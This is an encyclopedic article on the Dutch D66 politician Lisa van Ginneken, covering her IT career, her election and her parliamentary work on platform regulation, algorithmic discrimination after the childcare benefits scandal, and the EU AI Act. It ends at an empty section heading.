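# Lisa van Ginneken: career and digital policy work in the Dutch parliament

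## From software developer to member of parliament, 1991–2021

Lisa van Ginneken (born 1972) is a Dutch politician and former IT consultant. She sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, for the social-liberal party Democrats 66 (D66) from 31 March 2021 to 5 December 2023. She was the House's first openly transgender member, and much of the press coverage of her election focused on this. She worked mainly on digital policy, covering privacy, government IT and the rules for algorithms. Later she also spoke for her party on rail and mobility.

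Van Ginneken was one of the few members of parliament who had written software for a living. She took her seat less than three months after a Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly through automated risk selection. Her record therefore gives a fairly close view of what a specialist can do about such systems as one of 150 members.

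### A career in IT

Van Ginneken grew up in Oosterhout, a small city in the south of the Netherlands. As a teenager she earned pocket money by developing games for the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, according to the July 2021 DutchNews interview *Transgender equality, better data ethics are both human right issues*. From 1991 to 1995 she studied business informatics, the study of organisations' information systems, at the West-Brabant University of Applied Sciences.

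She began as a software developer at TAS Groep. In 1997 she moved to Inter Access Cens as a manager and consultant, and from 2000 to 2006 she was a senior consultant at Verdonck Klooster & Associates. She then set up her own business, Grip op ICT ("a grip on IT"), where she worked as a consultant, coach and trainer. From 2014 she had another company, cnxy, where she coached, trained and managed organisational change.

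Van Ginneken's work with public bodies is the part of her earlier career most relevant to her later work. In PONT Data&Privacy's *Lisa van Ginneken (D66): "Involve Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens earlier in legislation"* (2023), she said she had spent about ten years consulting on digitalisation in the public sector. That work raised questions about how to use technology for the public good and what trade-offs that involves, and she said she met the same questions "one-to-one" in parliament. She added that people in the field did not have to explain everything to her and that she brought a network with her. This is her own assessment of how useful her experience was. Her jobs had mostly dealt with how organisations choose IT and adapt to it, and less with the statistical models that were about to become a political subject.

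### Transvisie and the human rights institute

Alongside her business, Van Ginneken worked for Transvisie, a small Dutch organisation that represents transgender people. She became a coordinator there in 2016, joined the board, and took over as chair in October 2017. *Voorzitter bestuur*, Transvisie's profile for the post of chair, describes an organisation with about 90 volunteers, funded partly by the health ministry and partly by donors. The volunteers provided information, put people in touch with each other and lobbied.

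The lobbying was largely about health care. In *Interview with Lisa van Ginneken* (Monika, 2021), published on 1 March, shortly before the 2021 election, she told the blogger Monika Kowalska that when she became chair, one academic hospital provided most transgender care in the country, with long waiting lists and the same treatment path for everyone. She approached care providers, insurers, civil servants and politicians to get the care spread over more places. By the time of the interview, she said, three academic hospitals were working with networks of local providers, but demand had grown so fast that waiting times had still doubled. Workplace Pride, a group for inclusion at work whose advisory board she later joined, says she "significantly raised awareness" at Transvisie.

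Before entering parliament, she also helped win a parliamentary resolution on transgender care through her contacts in D66. The resolution asked professionals for criteria for quickly identifying which clients need a psychological assessment before medical treatment.

In October 2019 she took a seat on the council that advises the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. The institute judges individual complaints under equal treatment law and monitors how the country carries out the UN disability convention. It had also chosen digitalisation and gender equality, the two fields Van Ginneken had worked in, as long-term themes for 2020 to 2023. She gave up this post and the chair of Transvisie when she entered the House.

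### Why she stood

Van Ginneken decided to enter politics in reaction to Thierry Baudet, leader of the far-right party Forum for Democracy. In the 2019 provincial election campaign, Baudet drew large audiences, and his party went on to win 14% of the vote, more than the governing liberals of prime minister Mark Rutte. Van Ginneken told DutchNews that Baudet's speeches set groups in society against each other. She made her decision after he complained that Dutch women cared more about their careers than about providing offspring. She felt this reduced women to "battery hens", and her reaction was, "I've had it with this man. I'm going into politics."

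She gave the same account in myGwork's *The Netherlands Welcomes its First Transgender Member of Parliament* (2021), but traced the wish further back. Since living as a woman, she had noticed that society gave her less room than before and that some groups get fewer chances than others. For example, before training a group of IT professionals, she asked their manager how the team felt about the course and heard that one of them thought it would be fine as long as the trainer was nice to look at. She told Monika that nobody had ranked her looks above her skills until then.

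In the Netherlands, political parties decide who appears on their candidate lists. D66 asked for "personalities with guts" in its candidate profile, *Tweede Kamerlid 2021* (2020), and accepted 206 applications. According to D66's *Toelichting advies Lijstadviescommissie TK2021* (2020), a committee read the letters and CVs, interviewed nearly a hundred people in pairs, gave some of them a practical exercise, and called referees. It then saw just over fifty people again for a second round that included a talk about integrity. The party's leader, Sigrid Kaag, and its chair, Anne-Marie Spierings, used the results to recommend an order for the list. D66's *Advieslijst Tweede Kamerverkiezingen 2021* (2020) contains 65 names, including Van Ginneken's. Party members decided the final order in a vote that ran until 1 December 2020. Van Ginneken was 22nd on the final list, printed in D66's magazine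 for members, *Democraat* (2021).

That was a doubtful place. D66 had won 19 seats at the previous election, in 2017.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The government fell between the party's vote and the national one over a benefit that helps Dutch parents pay for a nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays this money in advance, based on what parents report, and checks the claims afterwards. It cannot look closely at every claim, so its benefits department used a computer model that gave each application a risk score based on a set of indicators. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so parents without it were more likely to be checked, regardless of what they had done.

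When officials checked a claim and found that a document was missing or that a parent had not paid the full personal contribution, they often reclaimed the benefit for the entire year, not just the disputed part. The debt could run to tens of thousands of euros and ruin a family. Once the debt passed a certain threshold, the tax office automatically classed the parent as a fraudster, according to DutchNews, and a parent with that label could not count on an ordinary repayment plan. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, puts the number of people wrongly labelled this way in the tens of thousands.

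The algorithm was only partly to blame for this. Officials also went after parents without using the model, for instance by stopping payments to all the clients of a childminding agency they suspected. They routinely reclaimed the full amount because of a strict reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years. The model contributed to the harm by directing suspicion towards certain people in a way they could not see.

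In the summer of 2020 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found that parts of the benefits department's processing of personal data between 2014 and 2018 had been unlawful and discriminatory, Computable reports. A parliamentary committee of inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The report criticized ministers and civil servants, but also parliament, which had made the law, and the administrative courts. In early 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and management, looked beyond the tax authority and concluded that civil servants often hid behind computer models and paid too little attention to whether those models discriminated.

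Rutte's third cabinet, a coalition of four parties including D66, resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. Kaag wrote in the members' magazine that after the committee's report the party could only take political responsibility, and she called the resignation the ultimate recognition of what innocent people had suffered. Van Ginneken had played no part in the affair, but she was campaigning for a party that shared the blame. The party's campaign leader, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, expected the coronavirus to dominate the election agenda but thought the scandal would matter too. D66 proposed to replace the whole benefits system with a fixed tax credit or payment for everyone, and to make childcare free.

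### Twenty-second on the list

She campaigned on three subjects: the rights of transgender and intersex people, a stronger position for patients in health care, and what she called "an honest and more balanced digital society". On digital policy, she told Monika that she worried about the apparently uncontrolled power of big technology and social media companies. She was also concerned about the Dutch government's eagerness to collect, link and analyse data about the public, which she saw as a threat to fundamental rights. The cabinet had fallen six weeks earlier, which made this concern concrete. She also spoke openly about her tactics, saying that the prospect of a first transgender member drew attention and progressive voters, and that the other two subjects were meant to broaden her profile.

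The digital theme also suited D66, whose technology programme, *Techvisie 2.0* (2020), counted accessibility and explainability among the principles of good administration. Explainability means that a government body should be able to tell a citizen how its software reached a result. The party also had a gap to fill because Kees Verhoeven, whom the programme's web page describes as known for work on privacy and better digital government, left the House in 2021 after eleven years.

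During the campaign, Van Ginneken received what she called "a deluge" of abuse. Researchers at Utrecht Data School, working for the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer*, counted hate messages sent to the women standing for parliament, and she ranked fourth.

Because of the pandemic, polling stations opened on three days, from 15 to 17 March 2021. A Dutch ballot paper is a very large sheet that lists each party's candidates in a numbered column. ProDemos' *Stembiljet voor de verkiezing van de leden van de Tweede Kamer* (2023) reproduces one for Utrecht. The voter colours in the white dot in front of one candidate's name, which counts as a vote for both the party and the candidate. The parties' national totals determine how many of the 150 seats each one gets. A vote for a candidate below the party leader, who is at the top of the list, is a preference vote.

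Preference votes can move a candidate ahead of others on the party's list, but the threshold is high. In 2021 there were about 10.4 million valid votes, or roughly 69,500 for each seat. A candidate with at least a quarter of that number, about 17,400, gets a seat first, provided that the party has won enough seats. The remaining seats go to the other candidates in list order.

Van Ginneken received 10,969 votes, a lot for someone in 22nd place on the list but well under the threshold for winning a seat on personal votes. She entered the House because D66 won 24 seats, more than most pollsters had expected. With 21 seats, she would have had to wait for someone higher on the list to give up their seat, as members who become ministers normally do.

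### Spokespersons and motions

She was sworn in on 31 March. Four weeks later, she was one of 60 women in the House (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

D66 divided policy subjects among its 24 members of parliament. A party's spokesperson on a subject reads the documents, speaks in the debates, questions the minister, and advises colleagues how to vote. Van Ginneken became the spokesperson for digital affairs. D66 deliberately did not make her its spokesperson for transgender people in general. Jeanet van der Laan took equality, and Wieke Paulusma took health care, including transgender care. Van Ginneken kept the technical side of how passports and official records register gender, which is partly an IT question. She told DutchNews that it would do the transgender community no good if people thought "oh, transgender issues again" each time she walked to the podium. She wanted to show that its members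 had other expertise.

She also lost some influence in the new job. As a lobbyist she could call an official she knew at the health ministry, but as a member of parliament she had to go through the minister. In return she could use the formal instruments of the House. Members can amend a bill before the vote on it or write a bill of their own. Most often they use a motion, a short proposal that asks the government to do something. A motion needs a majority, and even then it does not legally bind the government. A minister may decline to carry it out, but must then explain why to the House, which can withdraw its confidence.

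She saw an example on her own subject within a month. At the end of April 2021, the House debated the secret cabinet minutes about the childcare benefits scandal, which the government had just released. Jesse Klaver and Lilianne Ploumen, the leaders of two left-wing parties, put forward a motion to stop the government's use of discriminatory algorithms as soon as possible. Computable reports that only three parties on the right voted against it, so D66 was part of the large majority. The harder work of establishing which algorithms the government was using, and which of them discriminated, still had to be done.

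## The committee on Digital Affairs and her aims for digital rights, 2021

Half a year before Van Ginneken won her seat, the House of Representatives accepted that the way it worked was part of the problem with digital policy. Members do most of their detailed work in standing committees, each covering one minister's field, and digital policy did not fit into any of them. In July 2019 the House had set up a temporary committee to look into this. Kathalijne Buitenweg of the green party GroenLinks chaired it, and Kees Verhoeven, Van Ginneken's predecessor at D66, was vice-chair.

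The Tweede Kamer's *Update vereist* ("Update required") presented its findings on 28 May 2020. Its clearest example was about artificial intelligence. On 8 October 2019, three cabinet members each sent the House a letter on AI. One covered economic strategy, another covered public values and human rights, and the third covered safeguards for the government's own data analysis. The cabinet had coordinated the letters, but the House sent them to three committees, where different spokespersons dealt with them separately.

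Buitenweg's committee found similar gaps elsewhere. When the House debated automatic number plate recognition, the parties argued about how long the authorities could keep the records but didn't discuss whether they wanted the technology at all. Often no more than five members worked on digital subjects at any one time. They tended to ask the government for studies and action plans, and seldom pushed for rules. More and more of the rules came from the EU, whose plans the House did not follow closely enough.

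The main recommendation was to create a standing committee. The Christian Democrat Van der Molen proposed this in a motion, which passed on 6 October 2020. Only the far-right PVV voted against it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering* (2020). Van der Molen also had the House's rules of procedure amended so that the committee would start after the election, whatever the next coalition did with the digital portfolio.

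### The committee's remit

Van Ginneken was a member of the committee on Digital Affairs from its start in April 2021. Its first chair was Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party. Computable reported that it had 35 members and 31 substitutes, although the accompanying list has only 34 names. With either 34 or 35 members, the committee included more than a fifth of the House.

At its first formal meeting, on 12 May, the committee asked eight of its members to work out what it should cover. The Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 12 mei 2021* (2021) lists Van Ginneken among them, along with Leijten. The committee put off introductory meetings with the data protection authority, the public prosecution service and several advisory bodies until the eight had finished.

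The result went to the other committees on 9 June in a letter, *Reikwijdte taakstelling commissie DiZa en overdracht dossiers* (Leijten, 2021). It set out five tasks, taken almost word for word from Buitenweg's report. The most important was to lead on digital questions that involved several committees. The letter also added six themes, ranging from cybersecurity to the government's own use of technology. It placed decisions made by algorithms under "digital fundamental rights and data ethics" and the proposed AI Act under emerging technologies.

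Other committees kept some digital topics after the new committee was formed. The health committee remained responsible for patient records and the education committee for teaching software, and Leijten had to ask the other chairs to review their files and decide what to hand over. There is a good argument for this division, since a health spokesperson knows how hospitals work, but it left some of the old fragmentation in place, as Van Ginneken found with her first large assignment.

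### Rapporteur on the EU's platform laws

On 27 May 2021 the committee appointed Van Ginneken and Queeny Rajkowski, of Rutte's liberal party VVD, as rapporteurs on two EU proposals, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van donderdag 27 mei 2021* (2021). A rapporteur follows a file for the whole committee, talks to officials and outside experts, and reports back, so that colleagues who have not read the proposals can still question the minister in time. Rapporteurs do not take part in the negotiations themselves. National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, and the House has most influence on the Dutch position before the Council has fixed its own. Ministers were due to fix the Council's position on these proposals on 25 November.

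The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services deal with illegal content. A company that hosts other people's posts is in principle not liable for them, but it must act promptly once it learns that something is illegal. Governments may not require it to monitor everything its users post. At least once a year, the largest platforms must also examine how people could misuse their services, for instance by spreading disinformation to disrupt an election, and have independent auditors check their work.

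The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses the economic power of "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses can hardly avoid them. The Dutch government expected about fifteen companies to qualify. The act imposes obligations and prohibitions on gatekeepers that are meant to leave customers and competitors with a choice.

Rajkowski and Van Ginneken (2021) reported to the committee on 29 October in *Eindverslag rapporteurschap DSA en DMA*, mostly describing where the negotiations stood. For example, member states were to have three months to appoint a regulator and pass the necessary national laws, but the Dutch cabinet considered eighteen months the bare minimum. The DSA makes the country where a company is established responsible for supervising it, and many countries distrusted enforcement by Ireland and Luxembourg. The rapporteurs also passed on a warning that a proposed exemption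 for media organisations would protect disinformation spread through media channels.

Their only requests were that their colleagues adopt the report, end the assignment and ask the economic affairs committee to use the findings. They made no demands of the government. The economic affairs committee led the decisive debate on 16 November, although Digital Affairs had taken over both files in May. Four committees were formally involved, but only four members attended, including the chairman.

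### The polarisation brake

Van Ginneken again spoke for D66 in that debate, and this time she made demands. She wanted to limit the effect of harmful content, curb the platforms' "hunger for data" and give users more choice. These demands closely match the three problems that the Rathenau Instituut, the research institute that advises parliament on technology, had described two months earlier in its briefing *De toekomst van online platformen (2)* (2021).

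Van Ginneken proposed a "polarisation brake", under which platforms would give angry and neutral reactions the same weight when deciding how widely to spread a post. She said Facebook's algorithm gave angry reactions more weight than likes. She rejected a general duty on platforms to keep harmful material off their sites, because people disagree about what is harmful and such a duty invites censorship, but she thought platforms could do more than wait for complaints.

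The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2021) shows how hard it was for Van Ginneken to explain her idea. Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV asked who would decide what was harmful. Rajkowski asked how many people a post could reach before its spread was slowed. The minister, Stef Blok, imagined a corrupt government in a comic-book country using a ban on polarising software to silence an opposition campaign. Van Ginneken answered each time that nobody would judge opinions or cap a post's reach. Blok accepted that his example did not quite fit, but still found the idea risky because anger at a corrupt government can be justified.

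She was partly responsible for the confusion, because she had also compared the brake to the dead man's switch that stops a train when its driver falls asleep, and said it should work when a post suddenly spreads on strong emotion. Blok's objection applies to that mechanism, which is different from equal weighting. Equal weighting avoids the objection but is weaker, because angry posts will still spread furthest if they attract more reactions. Blok preferred the DSA's requirement that large platforms account publicly for their effects each year.

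She made no more progress on interoperability, which would let a WhatsApp user message someone on Signal. She argued that people stay with a platform because their friends and customers are there, so a competitor with a better product has little chance. Blok replied that the Netherlands, France and Germany had already failed to get a narrower obligation for dominant platforms into the DMA. He did not support a broader one, because companies deserve some reward for building convenient services. Van Ginneken said the purpose was to let smaller firms benefit from the position of the largest.

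She wanted platforms to base advertising on preferences that users had stated, instead of tracking users across the internet. She said this would bring in similar revenue, but gave no figures. EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had told the committee that a complete ban on personalised advertising went too far because small businesses rely on such advertising to find customers. In May, the Dutch cabinet had told GroenLinks that the risks were not yet clear enough to justify much stricter rules, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021).

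The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, and Van Ginneken got part of what she had asked for. The DMA obliges gatekeepers to make their messaging services work with those of competitors that request it, and the DSA bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation. Neither act contains a polarisation brake. The member states and the European Parliament negotiated the texts, and her questions can have played only a very small part.

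### Human review and supervision

The two acts dealt mainly with companies. In her July interview with DutchNews, Van Ginneken had also addressed the government's own algorithms. Drawing on the childcare benefits scandal, she concluded that where an algorithm can have drastic consequences, a person should review its assessment before it becomes a decision, and that officials should have the authority to depart from the rules in exceptional cases.

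The scandal is a difficult test for the first of these. Officials at the benefits department already checked the applications that the model flagged, but this did not prevent the harm. An official who opens a flagged file can see that a document is missing, but not how many similar files the model passed over, so a bias in the selection does not show up in any single case. Human review can even make a biased model look accurate, because officials who check one group more often will find more mistakes in that group.

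Her second conclusion deals with a different failure, the full-year reclaims over small errors, which a reviewer with the power to make exceptions could have stopped. But discretion also has dangers, as the officials had shown by acting against whole childminding agencies.

Finding bias in the selection requires comparing results across groups of people. The independent supervision of algorithms that Van Ginneken demanded therefore matters more here than the review of individual cases, provided that the supervisor can see the data and has time to study them. She told DutchNews that the data protection authority could not cope with its workload and needed more resources. In her later interview with PONT Data&Privacy, she described asking the infrastructure minister, Mark Harbers, whether he had calculated how much extra work a planned truck levy would create for the regulator, which he had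 not. She said she would raise the regulator's role with every new law.

She also thought that a regulator could not grow forever, so companies should check their own compliance and the regulator should assess those checks, "just as we do with financial reporting". The DSA uses a similar method for the largest platforms. This method saves the regulator work but gives companies a good deal of say over what gets measured. Financial reporting also relies on detailed accounting standards, and in 2021 there were no comparable standards for judging whether an algorithm was fair.

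### Biased data and control over data

Van Ginneken explained bias to DutchNews with a deliberately crude example. If a racist researcher feeds his files into an algorithm that predicts crime, it will label every person of colour a criminal. She said the technical knowledge to avoid this had long existed but people often failed to apply it.

Real cases are usually less obvious. Buitenweg's committee had described a recruitment system at Amazon that put women's applications at the bottom of the pile. The system had learned from historical data on the IT industry, where more men than women work. This could happen without anyone being sexist, and more careful record-keeping would not have prevented it, because even accurate records can reflect an unequal industry. Bias could enter the benefits department's model in another way, because it used nationality as one of its indicators. Van Ginneken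 was right that the way people gather data makes a difference, but so does the choice of what a system should predict and which facts it may use.

Her central idea on privacy was "self-determination", by which she meant that people should have more control over where and how others use their information. She thought the law on personal data was good, but that in practice people tick a box and have no further say. Self-determination works best where people have a real choice. She pointed out in November that few users read a platform's terms and many cannot easily leave. A parent who applies for childcare benefit has even less choice, because the tax authority needs the data to pay. In government systems, the checks on officials that she also called for therefore matter more than consent.

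She told DutchNews that social media platforms should do more to filter out messages and repeat offenders. She said they should also explain why they remove a post or block someone, so that people can correct their mistakes, and should not act like "some sort of Emperor Nero". By November she was putting more emphasis on slowing the spread of messages than on removing them, an approach that relies less on a platform's judgement about content.

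### Dependence on the United States and China

In September 2021 Van Ginneken told iBestuur, a Dutch publication on digital government, that Europe should invest more in its own technology industry. She considered Europe's dependence on the United States and China a threat to privacy. In *Europese techvisie*, a paper from her party, D66, Verhoeven had already written that Europe had lost the race for the largest internet companies to the Americans and depended on Chinese firms for 5G networks.

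Blok partly agreed. In November he told her and the other members that European legal principles are much harder to apply to platforms based in the United States and China. But he cared mainly about having several suppliers to choose from, and could not promise that any would be European. He thought good competition rules might be enough. Van Ginneken also wanted public investment, a more expensive and slower approach, since new companies would face the same network effects she had described in the debate.

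She did not want the government to stop using American services in the meantime. When PONT Data&Privacy asked about a new agreement between the Dutch government and Google Cloud, she admitted she had not looked into it closely. She said the privacy promises had to be verifiable, but that it would be "a little crazy" for the government to refuse services its citizens used every day. Four years after her iBestuur interview, the Rathenau Instituut's *Koers zetten richting digitale autonomie* (2025) invited parliament to choose a route to digital autonomy and noted continuing disagreement about how much autonomy was desirable and what the market and the state should each do.

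## Her questions on the EU AI Act, and what became of them

On 24 November, eight days after the debate on the platform laws, Van Ginneken questioned Stef Blok again, this time about artificial intelligence. The committee on Digital Affairs had called him in because EU ministers were due to meet on 3 December. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. Most other systems would face light duties or none.

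Again only four members attended, according to the Tweede Kamer's official record. Van Ginneken spoke first and spent all three of her minutes on the AI Act. Van Weerdenburg of the PVV, who chaired the meeting, complained that members had to judge draft articles that nobody had published yet. Blok had some sympathy but could not promise much. The act needed only a qualified majority of member states, so the Netherlands could not block it, and on privacy the country often belonged to a very small group that wanted stricter rules. The EU adopted the act in 2024. In several places it resembles what Van Ginneken asked for, but nothing in the Dutch record shows that her questions changed the text.

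### A human rights assessment before use

Van Ginneken wanted a compulsory human rights assessment before anyone put a high-risk system into use. She could not find one in the draft and asked whether it should be included. She also asked whether the Dutch government should start doing such assessments itself, given its recent failures with discriminatory AI in fraud control.

Blok answered that nobody in the EU may violate human rights anyway, and that the draft made this broad principle workable by reserving the heaviest checks for high-risk systems. He opposed extra national tests, arguing that if the Netherlands could add its own, so could a corrupt country like the one he had invented for the previous debate.

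She replied that a general prohibition does not help much if officials discover a violation only after a system has harmed people, as in the childcare benefits scandal. She was happy to limit the assessment to high-risk systems, and said the government could set an example without imposing a duty on anyone else. Blok said the draft probably covered her request already, but he wanted his lawyers to check.

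Van Ginneken knew he meant the part of the draft that required a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements before it goes on the market. She said the assessment covered matters such as the data used but left open what framework to test against. A supplier can show that its data are in order without anyone asking whether a city should use the system to choose which welfare recipients get a home visit.

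She asked for a written answer by Friday. Kajsa Ollongren, the interior minister and a fellow member of D66, replied in time, on 26 November, in the Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording vraag over verplichte mensenrechtentoets bij hoog risico AI-systemen* (2021). Ollongren was sympathetic to the proposal. She pointed out that privacy law already required an assessment for risky uses of personal data, and that this assessment also covered discrimination. She described the conformity assessment as a check on the draft's own requirements, such as sound data and understandable technology. That rather supported Van Ginneken's point, because such requirements help to protect rights but do not amount to an assessment of them. Ollongren promised no new duty and first wanted to see whether existing and planned measures together gave enough protection.

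One of those measures was the IAMA, a method that Utrecht University had developed for her ministry in 2021. The current version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a tool for discussion and decision-making among the people who develop or use an algorithm. It also works for algorithms that are not AI. The first version had 57 questions: eight on the algorithm's purpose, 23 on the data and the algorithm itself, 19 on its use, and only seven directly on human rights. Using the IAMA was voluntary in 2021.

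In March 2022, a motion by Kauthar Bouchallikh (GroenLinks) and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) called on the government to make the assessment compulsory before it used any algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them (*Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2022). This went further than Van Ginneken's request, which covered only high-risk systems. Dekker-Abdulaziz was the D66 member who took over the AI debates from Van Ginneken. The House adopted the motion in early April, according to Utrecht University's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022).

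The result was weaker than the motion. Central government agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using the IAMA or a similar tool. In June 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz noted in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) that government bodies still made little use of the IAMA, and asked that it be compulsory for all new high-risk algorithms in central government. Computable reported that a large majority supported this motion too. Yet in December 2025 the state secretary for digitalisation, Van Marum, was still only recommending the IAMA. In the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), he told the Senate that he was exploring a more binding rule for certain types of algorithm and would report by the end of 2026.

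A duty alone would not guarantee good assessments. Blijden, Smeets and Van der Reijt (2026) examined ten completed IAMAs for the ministry. Four were thorough, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The ministry invited dozens of organisations and only five sent in documents, so these ten assessments may well be better than average. All the organisations told the researchers that the exercise had started a useful ethical discussion. But they tended to answer from their own point of view rather than that of the people the algorithm might affect, which was the perspective Van Ginneken had been asking for.

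The final AI Act contains the assessment she had found missing from the draft. Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do to them. They must also set out how people will supervise the system and what happens if things go wrong, including how to complain. This answers part of her objection about the missing framework, since organisations now know which questions to ask, but the article does not define how much risk is too much.

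Article 27 was supposed to apply from August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment came into force that postponed many of the act's high-risk duties, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 27 is in the third. For systems such as those used in benefits or policing, the new date is 2 December 2027, six years after Van Ginneken asked for the assessment.

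### Facial recognition in public places

The draft banned the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Earlier in 2021 the D66 group had asked whether the police could get around this by analysing the images a moment later, as the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021) records. By November the text under negotiation had closed that loophole, which Van Ginneken welcomed. She still objected to the exception for "serious crime", which she found much too broad. She asked Blok for a narrower definition, and for a ban until there were proper safeguards.

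Blok opposed a total ban because facial recognition has harmless uses, such as passport control. Van Ginneken said she had nothing against passport gates or unlocking a phone with one's face, but objected to scanning large numbers of innocent people in the hope of finding one criminal. The draft described serious crime partly as crime that carried a prison sentence, which includes many offences for which she thought mass scanning was disproportionate.

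Blok did not change his position on this point. He said the EU had defined serious crime in 2002 and he did not want a different definition for each new law. Using one definition makes the law more consistent, but this one was written for the European arrest warrant, which helps countries hand over suspects to each other. Fraud, for example, may be serious enough to justify extraditing one known suspect but not scanning everyone in a station.

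The final act is narrower than the draft on this point. It has its own list of sixteen offences, including terrorism, murder and armed robbery, and the police may search for a suspect in this way only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Separate exceptions cover finding certain victims and missing people and preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks.

Blok had left the question of police use to his colleagues at the justice ministry, Ferd Grapperhaus and Sander Dekker. They answered on 13 December, ten days after the EU meeting, in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de ministers van Justitie en Veiligheid en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2021). They wrote that the police did not use real-time facial recognition in public. The police used only CATCH, a system used after a crime to compare images of unknown people with a police database.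 The cabinet considered the draft's exceptions appropriate in principle. But each country would have to pass its own law before its police could use them, so the House could decide whether to allow any.

That is still how the rules work. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and it also covers identification with a short delay. In October 2024, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024) described a study into whether Dutch law should create exceptions. Without such a law, the Dutch police cannot use the exceptions in the act. Van Ginneken therefore got a stricter rule than Blok had been willing to promise, although a future parliament can relax it.

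CATCH falls outside the ban because the police use it after the event, not in real time. Van Ginneken had said in the debate that the police used facial recognition without a legal basis. The ministers disagreed, citing the police data law, which allows the police to process biometric data when strictly necessary. Amnesty International (2024) made the same accusation three years later and put the number of people in the CATCH databases at about 7.8 million. It asked the House to have all such systems stopped until the police had carried out and published a human rights assessment. The AI Act treats this kind of identification as high-risk, so most of the Act's duties for such systems now also start in December 2027.

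### Sorting people by ethnicity or gender

Laurens Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, asked Blok why the cabinet had not considered a complete ban on AI that sorts people by characteristics such as ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Blok replied that such sorting is generally illegal but can be necessary to find out whether a system discriminates. He mentioned recent news about how the tax authority had grouped people. Researchers could only have discovered this by grouping the data themselves.

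Van Ginneken supported Dassen but accepted Blok's point. She proposed that the act ban algorithms from using these characteristics, with an exception for people who check whether an algorithm discriminates.

An invented example shows why they would need this exception. A benefits office receives 10,000 applications, and its software flags 800 of them, or 8%, for a fraud check. From that figure an auditor cannot tell whether the software treats some people worse than others. Now suppose that the auditor also knows which of two groups each applicant belongs to, and which claims were correct:

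| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 400 (5%) | 400 (20%) |
| Applicants with a correct claim | 7,500 | 1,800 |
| Flagged despite a correct claim | 300 (4%) | 360 (20%) |

People in group B are four times as likely to face a check as people in group A. This could be partly because they make more mistakes, as 10% of their claims are wrong, against about 6% in group A. But mistakes don't explain the whole difference, because the last row shows that people in group B who have done everything right are five times as likely to come under suspicion as people in group A who have done the same.

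*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), an Eindhoven study for the human rights institute that Van Ginneken had once advised, describes both comparisons as common practice. All 14 data specialists interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector made them where they could, but they often lacked the data. An organisation usually knows whether a claim was correct only if it has checked it, so it would need to check a random sample as well. Information about groups is also hard to get. Sex and age are fairly easy to obtain, but EU privacy law in principle forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity or sexual orientation. Some use postcodes as a rough substitute for migration background.

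The study also shows the limits of the ban that Dassen and Van Ginneken wanted. A self-learning algorithm can reproduce a link with ethnicity through other data, even if its makers have removed ethnicity and its most obvious substitutes. The software in the example could produce exactly these figures without using the applicants' group. The audit exception would therefore probably have done more against discrimination than the ban.

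Blok also raised an objection he took from Rajkowski of the VVD, that a medical algorithm may need to know a patient's sex because medicines and symptoms can differ between men and women. Van Ginneken answered that dividing patients into men and women can itself lead to bad care for those who do not fit neatly into either category. That is a good reason to record sex more carefully, but it does not remove the need for the information. Blok was right that her ban, which exempted only audits, would have prohibited useful medical software. A second exception could have solved this, but others would probably have had to follow. Blok preferred to ban discrimination in general and check high-risk systems strictly.

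The AI Act mostly follows his approach. It has no general ban on sorting, but it prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to work out someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) comes close to Van Ginneken's audit exception by allowing the use of sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. It is an exception to privacy law rather than to a ban on sorting, but it gives auditors the access she thought they needed. The 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for this kind of work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

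### Vulnerable groups, a register and a supervisor

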